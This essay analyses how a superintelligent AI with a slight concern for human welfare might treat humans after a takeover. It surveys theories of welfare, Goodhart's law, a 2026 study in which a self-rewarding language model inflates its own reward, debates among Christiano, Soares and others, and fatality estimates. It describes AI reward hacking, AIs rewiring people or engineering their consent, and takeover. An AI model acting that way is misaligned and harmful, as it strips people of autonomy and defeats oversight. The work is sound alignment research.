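# What an AI that cared slightly about human welfare, by its own standard, might do to humans

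## What it means to maximize a small concern for human welfare

Much writing on AI risk concerns a future in which an AI system far more capable than people controls most of the resources within reach and does not share human values. Writers often assume that the system cares nothing for people and destroys them as a side effect of other projects. It might instead care a little. That might seem enough, because even a small share of those resources would be a lot. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. He wrote that most societies would spend far more than that on many minor aims, such as treating fictional characters well.

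Suppose an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to human welfare as it understands welfare. The hopeful view is that people would get a small reserve where they could live freely. Sceptics expect something stranger, such as the AI holding people permanently in the most pleasant state a brain can sustain, redesigning them so that almost anything satisfies them, or creating new minds that take fewer resources than humans to keep happy.

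The *welfare term* is the part of an AI's preferences that concerns how well humans fare, and here it carries very little weight. *The AI's own standard* is the measure by which the AI judges how well a human is doing, whether or not humans would accept it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect an AI to have fragments of human values rather than the complete set held weakly. An AI with the complete set, even at a trillionth of full strength, would presumably make good use of the few resources it gave to those values. To show how much a single missing value can matter, they describe a superintelligence that wants everything people want except novelty, and so repeats one "best" day forever, though they do not think that outcome likely.

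### Three theories of welfare

How a maximizer would use its budget depends on what it takes welfare to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts philosophers' theories of welfare into three families.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. An agent that maximized welfare by this measure would make pleasure as strong and as long-lasting as possible. It could probably go well beyond what humans can feel now. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal affects its reproduction nearly as much. Natural selection would therefore have tended to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures,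 and to dull repeated pleasures through boredom and tolerance. An agent that engineered minds would not have to keep either of these limits on pleasure.

The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. The objection persuades only someone whose idea of welfare includes more than experience, so an AI with a hedonist standard would not count plugging in as a loss.

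Desire theories avoid that difficulty. On these views a life goes well when the person's desires come true, and someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what they want if they only hallucinate writing it. But an AI could satisfy desires by changing either the world or the desires, and changing the desires may be easier. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a certain red button once. People could also be given desires that are easy to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, imagine a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking the drug. An AI tasked with satisfying human preferences would have a motive to hand it out.

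Philosophers saw this problem before anyone applied it to machines. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a powerful craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy because the drug is free and plentiful. If a theory simply adds up fulfilled desires, it implies that the addict is better off. One fix is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict. Another is to count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, but this would still include the desire of John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Both fixes help against a clumsy optimizer, but neither obviously stops one that can rewrite the higher-level desires too. Shulman and Bostrom think a designer could probably give a digital mind both a desire and second-order approval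 of that desire.

The third family lists goods that benefit a person for reasons beyond pleasure or desire, commonly including knowledge, friendship and achievement. This looks closest to what most people mean by flourishing, yet Shulman and Bostrom find that many items on such lists allow extreme versions. Friendship, for instance, might reduce to loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which a designer could recombine in the most efficient form. Humans are poorly suited to this, while a digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation to act on it, so a list theory tends to favour building new minds over improving old ones. The list could also include autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a standard that gave it real importance would protect people in a way that a pure pleasure standard cannot.

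Under all three theories, the AI might replace humans if its standard adds up welfare wherever it occurs instead of counting only the humans who now exist. *Suicidal Compassion*, an AI Frontiers critique of utilitarian thinking at AI companies, describes the additive argument that AIs could experience more pleasure per watt than humans.

None of these theories implies that anyone should do these things. A theory of welfare describes what is good for a person and leaves open what others may do to bring it about, so someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all interference with how people live. The grim outcomes require an agent that maximizes welfare as one of these theories defines it and has no other preferences that would restrain it.

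### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a pattern in the statistics usually breaks down once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. In its general form, Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. The measure is then a *proxy*: it stands in for something else and agrees with it in ordinary cases. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separated four ways in which this can happen, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave them simple models. Applied to welfare, they look like this:

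- Regressional: choosing the highest proxy score also chooses for error in the score. The villages that report the most happiness include some where people merely report generously.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but pushing on the proxy does not move the goal. People in good spirits sing more, and compulsory singing leaves their spirits where they were.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Across ordinary lives more pleasure goes with living better, but this may fail for a person held at the greatest pleasure a brain can sustain.
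- Adversarial: other agents exploit the proxy for ends of their own. If help goes to whoever reports the most distress, people who want help learn to report distress.

Regressional error is the mildest kind. If M is the proxy, G is the goal and M = G + noise, then a very high M is usually partly due to luck, so G will be lower than M. With well-behaved noise, the option with the highest M still has the highest expected G.

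Extremal Goodhart is the variant that matters most for the welfare term, and Garrabrant gives a small mathematical example of it. Two quantities, M and G, are positively correlated and each average zero, and only points within a fixed distance of the origin are possible. If you draw a few points at random and keep the one with the highest M, it tends to have a good G as well. Drawing more points improves both at first. With enough draws, however, the chosen point approaches the edge of the possible region where M is greatest, and G falls back to zero. At that extreme, the boundary determines G and the correlation no longer matters. Garrabrant also gives a human example. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

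The number of points drawn corresponds to *optimization strength*, which is how thoroughly an agent searches its options for the highest-scoring one and how far it can carry that option out. Demski and Garrabrant say that as optimization gets stronger, the variants tend to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They add that a proxy that would fail extremally under strong optimization may show no sign of trouble under weak optimization. So if an AI treats people well while it has few options, that is only limited evidence of what it would do with more options. Alignment writers use a related term, edge instantiation, for the tendency of the highest-scoring example of a concept to be extreme and unnatural.

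Optimizing a proxy can end badly, but Goodhart's law does not imply that it always will. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the proxy and the goal (the tail of the distribution), with long tails making harm more likely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work and, as its title indicates, allows for a benign case. Nobody knows what the tail would look like for an AI's standard of welfare, so we cannot tell from the mathematics alone which case applies.

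Goodhart's law also fits this case awkwardly. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect relative to the goal the optimizer intends, and an AI that maximizes its own standard gets exactly what it intends. The standard is a proxy only from the human point of view, where it stands in for what people would accept as a good life. This is worse in one respect, because the AI has no reason to correct its standard, as a regulator would on seeing a metric go wrong.

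### Two senses of wireheading

Discussions of these outcomes often use the word *wireheading*, which goes back to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves. In this report, it means directly producing in humans the mental state that a welfare standard measures, but machine learning researchers usually use it to mean an AI tampering with the measurement of its own reward.

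*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested wireheading in the machine sense on two small language models. In one condition, a model performed a task, graded its own answer, and received that grade as its reward. In the control condition, the reward came from an outside measure of quality. On a summarization task, the self-rewarded Llama-3.1-8B soon received a reward of about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. The control model's reward and quality were both about 0.20. A third version graded itself, but its grades didn't affect its reward. It also overrated its work, by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 for the self-rewarded model.

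An AI that tampered with its own reward would have no need to do anything to humans, since it could write a perfect welfare score into its own records. To wirehead people, an AI has to care about their actual condition as measured by its standard. Demski and Garrabrant describe a design, due to Daniel Dewey, in which an agent judges each plan by its present standard instead of predicting how much reward it will receive. Such an agent has no reason to hack its own score, because the hacked future rates poorly by its present standard. But it can still have a reason to alter humans. If the standard refers to satisfied human preferences, a future full of easily satisfied humans rates highly without any tampering with the score.

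### What a small weight buys

How much an AI would spend on people depends on the weight of the welfare term and also on its shape. Let R be the AI's total resources, x the part it spends on human welfare, and a and b the weights on welfare and on everything else. Suppose first that each use of resources has diminishing returns, of the kind a logarithm describes. The AI then maximizes

a ln(x) + b ln(R − x).

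At the best x, moving one more unit across makes no difference, so a/x = b/(R − x). Solving for x gives

x = aR/(a + b).

With weights of 1 to a trillion, people receive almost exactly a trillionth of R. They always receive something, because under a logarithm the first small amount of resources is worth far more than the next.

Now suppose that both terms are linear, so that every unit counts as much as the one before. The AI maximizes ax + b(R − x), which equals bR + (a − b)x. If b exceeds a, each unit spent on people lowers the total, and the welfare term gets nothing. This holds when b is a trillion times a, and equally when it is one per cent larger. Mixed cases behave differently again:

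| Returns on welfare | Returns on everything else | Resources for welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | aR/(a + b), a constant share |
| Linear | Linear | Nothing, if b exceeds a |
| Logarithmic | Linear | a/b units, however large R grows beyond that |
| Linear | Logarithmic | Everything above the first b/a units |

Linear preferences are not unusual. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an essay on how good the future could be, gives risk-neutral total utilitarianism as an example of a view with no upper limit on value, since more happy people always add more. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that many groups might come to value resources linearly after superintelligence arrives, once they have satisfied the part of their preferences that has diminishing returns. An AI with linear preferences could sincerely care a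 little about people and still give them nothing. Asking how an AI would spend its trillionth therefore assumes that its preferences take a form that leads it to give people something.

Yudkowsky similarly argues, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, that the small size of a request is not a reason to grant it. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Asking an AI that has enclosed the Sun to let that light through is proportionally like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks.

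For an AI with the output of one Sun, a trillionth is about 380 terawatts, or a 450th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That is too little to keep the planet lit as it is now, but many times the power that human civilization uses. For an AI with a hundred billion such stars, a trillionth is a tenth of a Sun, or more than two hundred million times Earth's sunlight. At that scale, a lack of resources would not explain a bad outcome for humans.

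### How hard the AI looks

A small weight on human welfare means a small budget for it, but gives no reason to expect that the AI will intervene lightly. Let a be the weight, x the resources spent on welfare, and k the welfare score that a method yields per unit of resources. The welfare term is then a ln(kx) = a ln(k) + a ln(x). The best x doesn't depend on k, but a higher k raises the total for any positive a, whether a is one half or one trillionth. So for a given budget, the AI ranks the ways of spending it in the same order at every weight, and picks the top one.

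If both terms are linear, k can even determine whether the AI spends anything on welfare, because the AI spends all its resources on welfare if ak is greater than b and none if ak is less than b. A welfare term outweighed a trillion to one would get nothing under ordinary methods, but it would get everything if the AI found a method of producing welfare that was more than a trillion times as productive.

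Some other feature of the agent would have to soften the search. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best fraction f of a set of actions that its designers trust on the whole. If the average error across that set is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, so for an agent choosing from the top one per cent it is at most a hundred times c. An AI with a welfare term of any size could either quantilize or search to the limit. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself, or to build successors that quantilize.

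If an AI searches thoroughly for the highest welfare score it can get from a fixed amount of resources, it can end up pushing people towards extreme pleasure or, if its standard counts new minds, creating very large numbers of them. If the welfare term has a ceiling, the AI would instead try to reach a set score with as few resources as possible and keep the rest for its other goals. The score can then stay modest while people lose everything that uses resources, including space, travel, tastes that take a lot to satisfy, and perhaps their bodies. Since people who want little take fewer resources to satisfy, the AI would also have a reason to redesign people to want less.

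The second pressure can also have mild results. If people already score above the ceiling, the AI may use the fewest resources by leaving them alone. But if that means giving up Earth's sunlight, and a smaller habitat would score as well, the AI would use fewer resources by keeping people in the habitat.

One objection is that careful search takes resources too. People do not research a two-dollar purchase for a week, and an AI that barely cares about humans might settle for the first acceptable arrangement, which could well be the existing one. The logarithmic model partly supports this objection. A search that uses an amount s and multiplies the yield by k is worth making only if s is less than about x ln(k), where x is the welfare budget. For a tenfold improvement, ln(k) is 2.3, so the AI would spend up to 2.3 times the budget on the search. On Christiano's $100 a year, that allows a $230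 search, which is far too little to redesign a nervous system. On a trillionth of the Sun, it allows a research effort larger than anything humanity has attempted. The objection is therefore strong for an AI with resources on today's human scale but weak for the kind of AI the question supposes.

The AI may not need to spend extra resources on the search. It would have had other reasons to learn how brains work, such as predicting the people it dealt with on its way to power, and it could reuse that knowledge with little extra effort. A commenter on Soares's essay similarly argues that guarding a human settlement would take very few of an advanced AI society's resources, because it would only be copying security capabilities it already used everywhere else. Even if the AI knew how to alter a brain, it would still have to alter eight billion of them, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that changing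 biological humans may take more resources than building digital minds that are happy from the start. The AI's existing knowledge would also include a very good idea of what people want and what they would say if asked.

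## The dispute between Paul Christiano and Nate Soares over an AI that cares a little

An AI could know exactly what people want and still judge their welfare by a standard that ignores their wants. In 2023 Christiano and Soares argued over whether an AI that cared slightly about people would act on their wishes. In his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explained why an AI with no concern for people would destroy them. In another, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argued that concern for minds unlike one's own is a human value, which an AI would not acquire just by being intelligent. Christiano did not dispute that narrower point, but he replied under both posts that Soares was neglecting AIs that care a very small amount.

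### What Christiano meant by kindness

Christiano used "kindness" in a narrow sense, for caring about whichever weak agents exist. He measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping them get what they want. He thought, for example, that besides any aesthetic concern for cows, people care a little about the actual cows getting what they want, and would try not to do anything the cows would find perverse if they understood it. Some highly optimized cow-shaped objects might satisfy a purely aesthetic concern better than cows do. People do kill cows, but for a meaningful gain. He estimated that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak agents in general.

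One commenter answered that people spend far more on things animals would object to, such as meat and eggs, than on protecting animals. This doesn't refute Christiano's claim, which is about what people do when little is at stake. But human treatment of animals, the best available example of slight kindness towards a weaker species, also includes slaughter on a huge scale.

Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only between a billionth and a trillionth, mostly by avoiding a delay of about a month that keeping Earth liveable might add to its expansion. Even a tiny preference about people, for or against them, would then outweigh the gain. He still gave roughly even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions. AIs at war with each other might need to expand fast, a weaker AI might kill people in order to win, and some AIs might have preferences about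 people or the Earth that conflict with human survival. He considered each of these more likely than death through pure indifference. Another commenter worried that readers would picture the outcomes in which billions were not killed as small utopias. Someone else replied that slight kindness in an AI probably does not closely predict human survival, since other preferences could outweigh the kindness and bargaining could save people without it, and Christiano agreed.

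Christiano and Soares also disagreed about whether an AI would come to care about humans even slightly. Christiano argued that humans, the one intelligent species we can observe, did develop this kind of concern, and that training rewards AIs for seeming kind and puts almost no pressure against so weak a trait. Soares thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grew more capable, was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano found one argument against his own view compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and this could remove its kindness if kindness is a handicap in training.

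### Soares's replies

Soares agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way. He called this trait "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other connotations. He doubted that an AI with some version of the trait would have the right version.

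An AI could interpret "satisfying preferences" in many ways. It might grant people wishes, though perhaps only the most careful would use them in ways that left them alive and well. It might go by what people say they want, by what their choices reveal, or by what they would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Soares gave the example of a baby, which has plenty of preferences but presumably none about growing up. An AI that served only the baby's present preferences might never let it age. Soares accepted that the AI could work out which interpretation people would choose, but argued that it might have no reason to prefer that one to the others.

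Soares also questioned whether humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would likewise teach it friendship instead of fulfilling its desires. An agent may devote no resources to an option, even one that needs very few, if it prefers a similar alternative.

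Christiano thought most people would behave differently and would try some other kind of help if they found that the creatures really disliked the first. He allowed that some utilitarians might, without reflection, "help" humans in a way most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this unusual. He imagined a member of the weaker species predicting, before humans arrived, that they would have strong opinions about its society and would transform it in some way as bad as killing its members. He thought this pessimist would be wrong about humans.

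Soares replied that the creatures might never object. He pictured beings whose preferences are not very consistent, who endorse each step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. This happens because nobody checks the outcome against what they would have wanted on reflection. He argued that it is easy to wreck people by giving them power before wisdom. Plenty of teenagers, he said, have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they could. Christiano answered that nobody needs a full theory of extrapolated volition to avoid outcomes as bad as death. He said that, in practice, people who try to respect others' preferences rely on ideas such as autonomy and self-determination.

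Part of the disagreement was over what counts as survival, so two people could agree about what an AI would do and still disagree about whether it had killed everyone. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he did not count an "optimized" facsimile of humanity as survival. He argued that people who set out to preserve nature might well change it deeply, to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit human tastes, and that an AI preserving humanity in the same spirit would produce a facsimile.

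Soares first guessed that an AI would not warp people into unrecognizable states, and that they would simply be dead. The conversation moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought this was at least a 1 in 1,000 possibility, because a messy training process might commonly produce preferences about existing agents, but he did not say where his estimate would settle.

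### Habryka's exaggerated human

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, doubted that kindness would keep its ordinary meaning in a very powerful mind. If an AI extended consideration to something human-like, he expected it to choose a "superstimuli" human, an exaggerated ideal that it would find much more worthy of kindness than current humans. For a language model, he speculated, this might be a set of cognitive processes far better suited than any person to producing internet text. The AI might regard the result as human, though Habryka mostly would not. In this scenario, existing people would get nothing from the AI's kindness, even if it never edited them, because it would direct that kindness at something else.

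Christiano objected that this treats existing creatures and merely possible ones impartially, which is typical of utilitarians but very rare among other people. Habryka thought the change would come from better concepts and need not involve any utilitarian theory. Modern people do not feel harsh for neglecting the gods and plant spirits their ancestors honoured, because they no longer think those concepts describe anything. An AI might come to see "agent", "existing" and "preference" in the same way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found it implausible that most people would, on reflection, want to kill people who wished to keep living.

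Two other commenters questioned whether the AI would push its kindness so far. One suggested that a slightly kind AI would see where its self-improvement was heading and steer away from anything horrifying. Habryka replied that the process would not feel horrifying to the AI. He was deeply horrified by the reasoning that had led some people he knew to hedonic utilitarianism, but they were not. The other commenter remarked that a nice person does not try to be maximally nice. On this view, kindness is one influence on an agent's plans, and the agent never searches for the kindest possible plan. Habryka's reply does not answer this second objection. Like the quantilizer, though, such an agent protects people only as long as it keeps choosing plans in that way.

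### The 2025 supplement

In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the question in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose for the sake of argument that an AI acquires a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. They then list ways this could go wrong.

In some of their examples, the AI gives people too much of what they ask for. In one, it grants every wish within an energy budget, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. In another, it separates people so that they can't kill each other, and all but the most cautious ruin their own minds or lives. In a third, it builds a small world that serves people's apparent desires, including those for spite and vengeance. In a fourth, it digitizes everyone and leaves them alone in a simulation, where the first to master the system become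 permanent dictators.

In other examples, the AI holds humanity to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or steers human development towards its own odd tastes. It might also count all animals as nearly equal "people" and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

Soares and Yudkowsky present these as illustrations and expect that reality will never start down this path. The list shows that an innocent phrase can be read in many ways. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do, because it doesn't show how probable each bad reading is. In a footnote, they accept that engineers could in theory build an AI that aims at whatever humans are trying to do, without listing every human value, but they think today's training methods are too crude for this.

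Their second argument is that an AI's other preferences would affect how it acted on its small ones. People who want to preserve nature also dislike agony, so a technologically mature humanity would probably do something about larvae that eat their way through living flesh, perhaps by supplying an anaesthetic. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them. But the analogy depends on what else the AI cares about. People's other values change how they would preserve nature because those values also concern animals. An AI whose other goals were all about distant galaxies would have reason to use fewer resources on humans, but no particular opinion about what humans should be like. An AI that picked up many preferences about humans in training would be more likely to want to edit them. A commenter on the 2023 exchange pointed out that such an AI might also pick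 up ugly preferences, such as enjoying power over others.

The symmetry example appears in another part of the supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. It responds to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI with a preference for simplicity would love humans because they are good simplifiers. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine someone making the same case for an AI that loves symmetry, since humans have matching left and right sides and make a great many wheels. But an AI could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically. Even if its idea of symmetry happened to rate humans very highly, it would have no reason to keep the present population. It could repeatedly clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer more symmetrical people, and store them all using as few resources as possible to make room for more.

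Soares and Yudkowsky use this example to describe AIs that value humans for some side effect, and they say an AI that cared about human welfare for its own sake would be different. But the same steps work if the AI values human pleasure instead of symmetry. The people alive today are not the happiest possible people, and keeping them happy would take fewer resources if they weren't left to run around. The steps fail if the AI cares whether these particular people agree to what it does with them, since a clone cannot consent for somebody else.

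### Essays and estimates since 2024

Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 essay about sunlight and Bernard Arnault's $77 to rebut one argument, that superintelligences would spare Earth because the solar system is large. Zack Davis, commenting on it, wanted him to address Christiano's case as well. Arnault has in fact given eight-figure sums to charity, and another commenter put the total at around $100 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of his wealth. But Davis added that an AI that cares might not be comforting. He cited the Superhappies, fictional aliens who care about humans to some extent but not in the way humans want. Yudkowsky observed that, at 100 watts each, eight billion people could go on living on 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, "if Something wanted to do that to us".

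Other writers have tried to quantify the outcome. Carl Shulman, who agreed with Christiano almost entirely, argued in a comment on Soares's post that accuracy matters here because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the distant universe. The figures below all assume that an AI has already taken over.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
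| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% that billions die |
| Greenblatt, first estimate | 50% that more than 99% of people die |
| Greenblatt, revised | About 40% that more than half die, and 20% that more than 99% die |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Half of all people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |
| Levin, 2026 | About 89% of people die on average |

Greenblatt's 2025 figures, from Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, use a broad definition of death. He counts a person as dead if an AI modifies them without their informed consent in a way that they would consider as bad as death, or that turns them into an extremely different person. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everybody's brain to approve of it. His survivors therefore exclude people the AI has remade against their will, but may include people living in shelters after it has boiled the oceans. He thinks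 it unlikely that an AI would actively want to kill or remake people, and puts the chance of mass death from this cause at about 8 per cent, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction. He expects that an AI that picked up an odd preference about humans in training would probably, on reflection, come to care about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

Readers disputed that low figure. One commenter replied to Greenblatt that if small motives count, then so do small motives to do something else with the Earth, such as making it beautiful or maximizing obedience to the law. Greenblatt answered that he had allowed for such motives, and that an AI could keep people alive with few resources even while wrecking the planet. Another reader guessed that if an AI took over with some human-related goals intact, the result would nearly always be crude simulated people constantly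 praising its work. Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. He gave about a 35 per cent chance that an AI would intrinsically care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive, and relied more on the possibility that other powers, such as aliens, would compensate it for doing so.

John-Clark Levin expects that an AI would kill either few people or almost everyone. To kill billions as a side effect and spare the rest, it would have to care about people enough to avoid a lethal takeover but too little to mind the collateral damage. He puts the survival of a small remnant of humanity in zoo-like conditions in the same category as extinction. He points out that when current AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona. If a future AI did the same, neither Christiano's calculation of trade-offs nor Soares's account of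 optimization would describe it well.

### Asking the people concerned

Christiano can answer most of these scenarios in much the same way, by saying that anyone trying to help asks the people concerned and stops if they object. This answer works well when the AI imposes something, since people would refuse to give way to a paradise for nematodes or to live forever under the morals of the 2020s. It works less well when people would say yes, as many would to an offer of unlimited wishes. It doesn't address the simulated dictators, because in that example the AI has left people to themselves.

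People's objections protect them only if those objections count under the AI's own standard. An AI that measures welfare by pleasure might correctly predict that people would refuse permanent bliss, but treat their refusal like a child's fear of an injection. For consultation to protect people, the standard has to be about the particular people who exist, or the AI can replace them with others who agree. It also has to treat an objection as a limit on what the AI may do. If agreement only adds to a score, the AI has a reason to produce it by persuading people or altering them until they approve. So the views that count must be the ones people held before the AI influenced them, and people must know what they are agreeing to.

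The AI must not rig the alternatives either. One commenter on Greenblatt's estimates imagined an AI that had manoeuvred people into a choice between dying, living at some basic standard, and becoming digital minds with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most people might choose to become digital, but the commenter called this ambiguous consent at best. The commenter also thought an AI could reasonably claim to know better than people what they would want after a month's thought. Greenblatt replied that an AI that kept people alive at all would probably do so to fulfil their preferences, and that not digitizing people who regard it as death would take only slightly more resources.

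Finally, the standard needs a default for when people disagree with each other or, like babies, cannot answer. The obvious default is to leave them alone, and one participant in the 2023 exchange asked why somebody afraid of botching an alien's preferences couldn't do that. This is a good question to put to Soares, since leaving someone alone requires no theory of welfare. But an AI that maximizes welfare by its own standard would score leaving people alone like any other option, and an untouched human life would rarely score highest.

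Humans might not pass this test themselves. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post described a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality holds that the best future is to build a machine that turns them all, including their children, into paperclips. These beings would strongly object to interference, but the commenter predicted that a significant faction of humanity would demand violent intervention anyway. The example is a little unfair to Christiano, because the children have not agreed to anything and someone who took consent seriously might intervene for their sake. Greenblatt offered a plainer case, in which aliens just want to keep living on their planet and humans could use it for computing. He expected humans to respect the aliens' wish. One reply was that humans might digitize the aliens regardless, because the benefits would be so large.

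Sincere agreement at every step is not enough to protect what a person cares about. Suppose a person accepts a series of offers from the AI, each time giving up one per cent of what they currently care about for something they think is worth it. After 100 offers they have kept about 37 per cent of their original concerns, and after 300 about 5 per cent. They might have refused that result if the AI had offered it at the start.

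In ordinary life, too, few adults want what they wanted at eight, and hardly anyone regards that as a disaster. But nobody searched through millions of possible childhoods for one that would lead, by steps the child would accept, to a particular kind of adult. An AI could do that kind of search. If it needs consent at each step but can choose the steps, consent restricts how it changes people, but the AI still decides what they become. The more thoroughly it searches, the more likely it is to find a series of steps that people would accept and that ends in whatever state it scores highest.

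Giving the original person a veto over the final state would prevent this, but it would also prevent most moral and personal growth and leave humanity stuck with the views of the 2020s. Under a workable rule, the AI would probably let people propose the changes themselves, tell them where a series of changes tends to lead, and keep the earlier steps reversible for as long as possible. Human helpers often follow rules like these, partly because the people they help badly can complain, refuse and retaliate. In a later discussion of the exchange, one writer argued that people learned to care for each other well through generations of this kind of resistance, and that a medieval person with superhuman power would probably have made their loved ones miserable. After a takeover, people could still complain, but they would have no way to make the AI change its behavior.

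## Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines on human smiles

Christiano and Soares argued about an AI that picks up a slight concern for people as a by-product of training. An older dispute is about machines that engineers deliberately teach to care, by showing them what happy people look and sound like. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wanted to teach machines this way instead of giving them laws. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws are always ambiguous and worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them.

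Under Hibbard's plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned as the basic emotions of more powerful machines. Human happiness would reinforce a machine's recent behavior, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict future human happiness and use those predictions as values.

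Hibbard saw that a machine that maximized average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people, so he preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to those who need it. He also thought it risky to make machines want human company, because people sometimes want to be alone. He did not discuss a machine that produced the signs of happiness by some means other than making people happy.

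### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky raised that possibility on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a drug he called "euphoride", or quintillions of microscopic mannequins, would satisfy Hibbard's standard just as well. Hibbard (2003) replied that any intelligent mind would develop a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, friends and freedom, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound. A machine that cared only about the sound could have an equally good model of the world, and would learn from it that a recording could produce the same sound.

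The version that became famous appeared in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he asked whether a superintelligence trained in Hibbard's way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard saw a draft in 2006 and replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that was more accurate than a human and would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* he called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

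Yudkowsky replied that a machine can easily tell two things apart, and that the difficulty is in how it classifies them. Suppose its trainers label some smiling people as positive examples and some dogs, cats and boats as negative ones. The rules "smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit these labels. The machine can't learn which rule the trainers had in mind, because the examples include no molecular smileys.

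Many other rules fit too. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule classifies each image as yes or no, so the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of that number. Which fitting rule a machine adopts depends on how it learns. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The network classified every test photograph correctly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize clouds.

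Hibbard answered that people agree about classifications well enough to understand each other, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same consensus. Nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human. Later technology supports Hibbard's argument on this narrow point, since today's language models can easily tell a smiley from a happy person and explain why nobody would want a galaxy of smileys.

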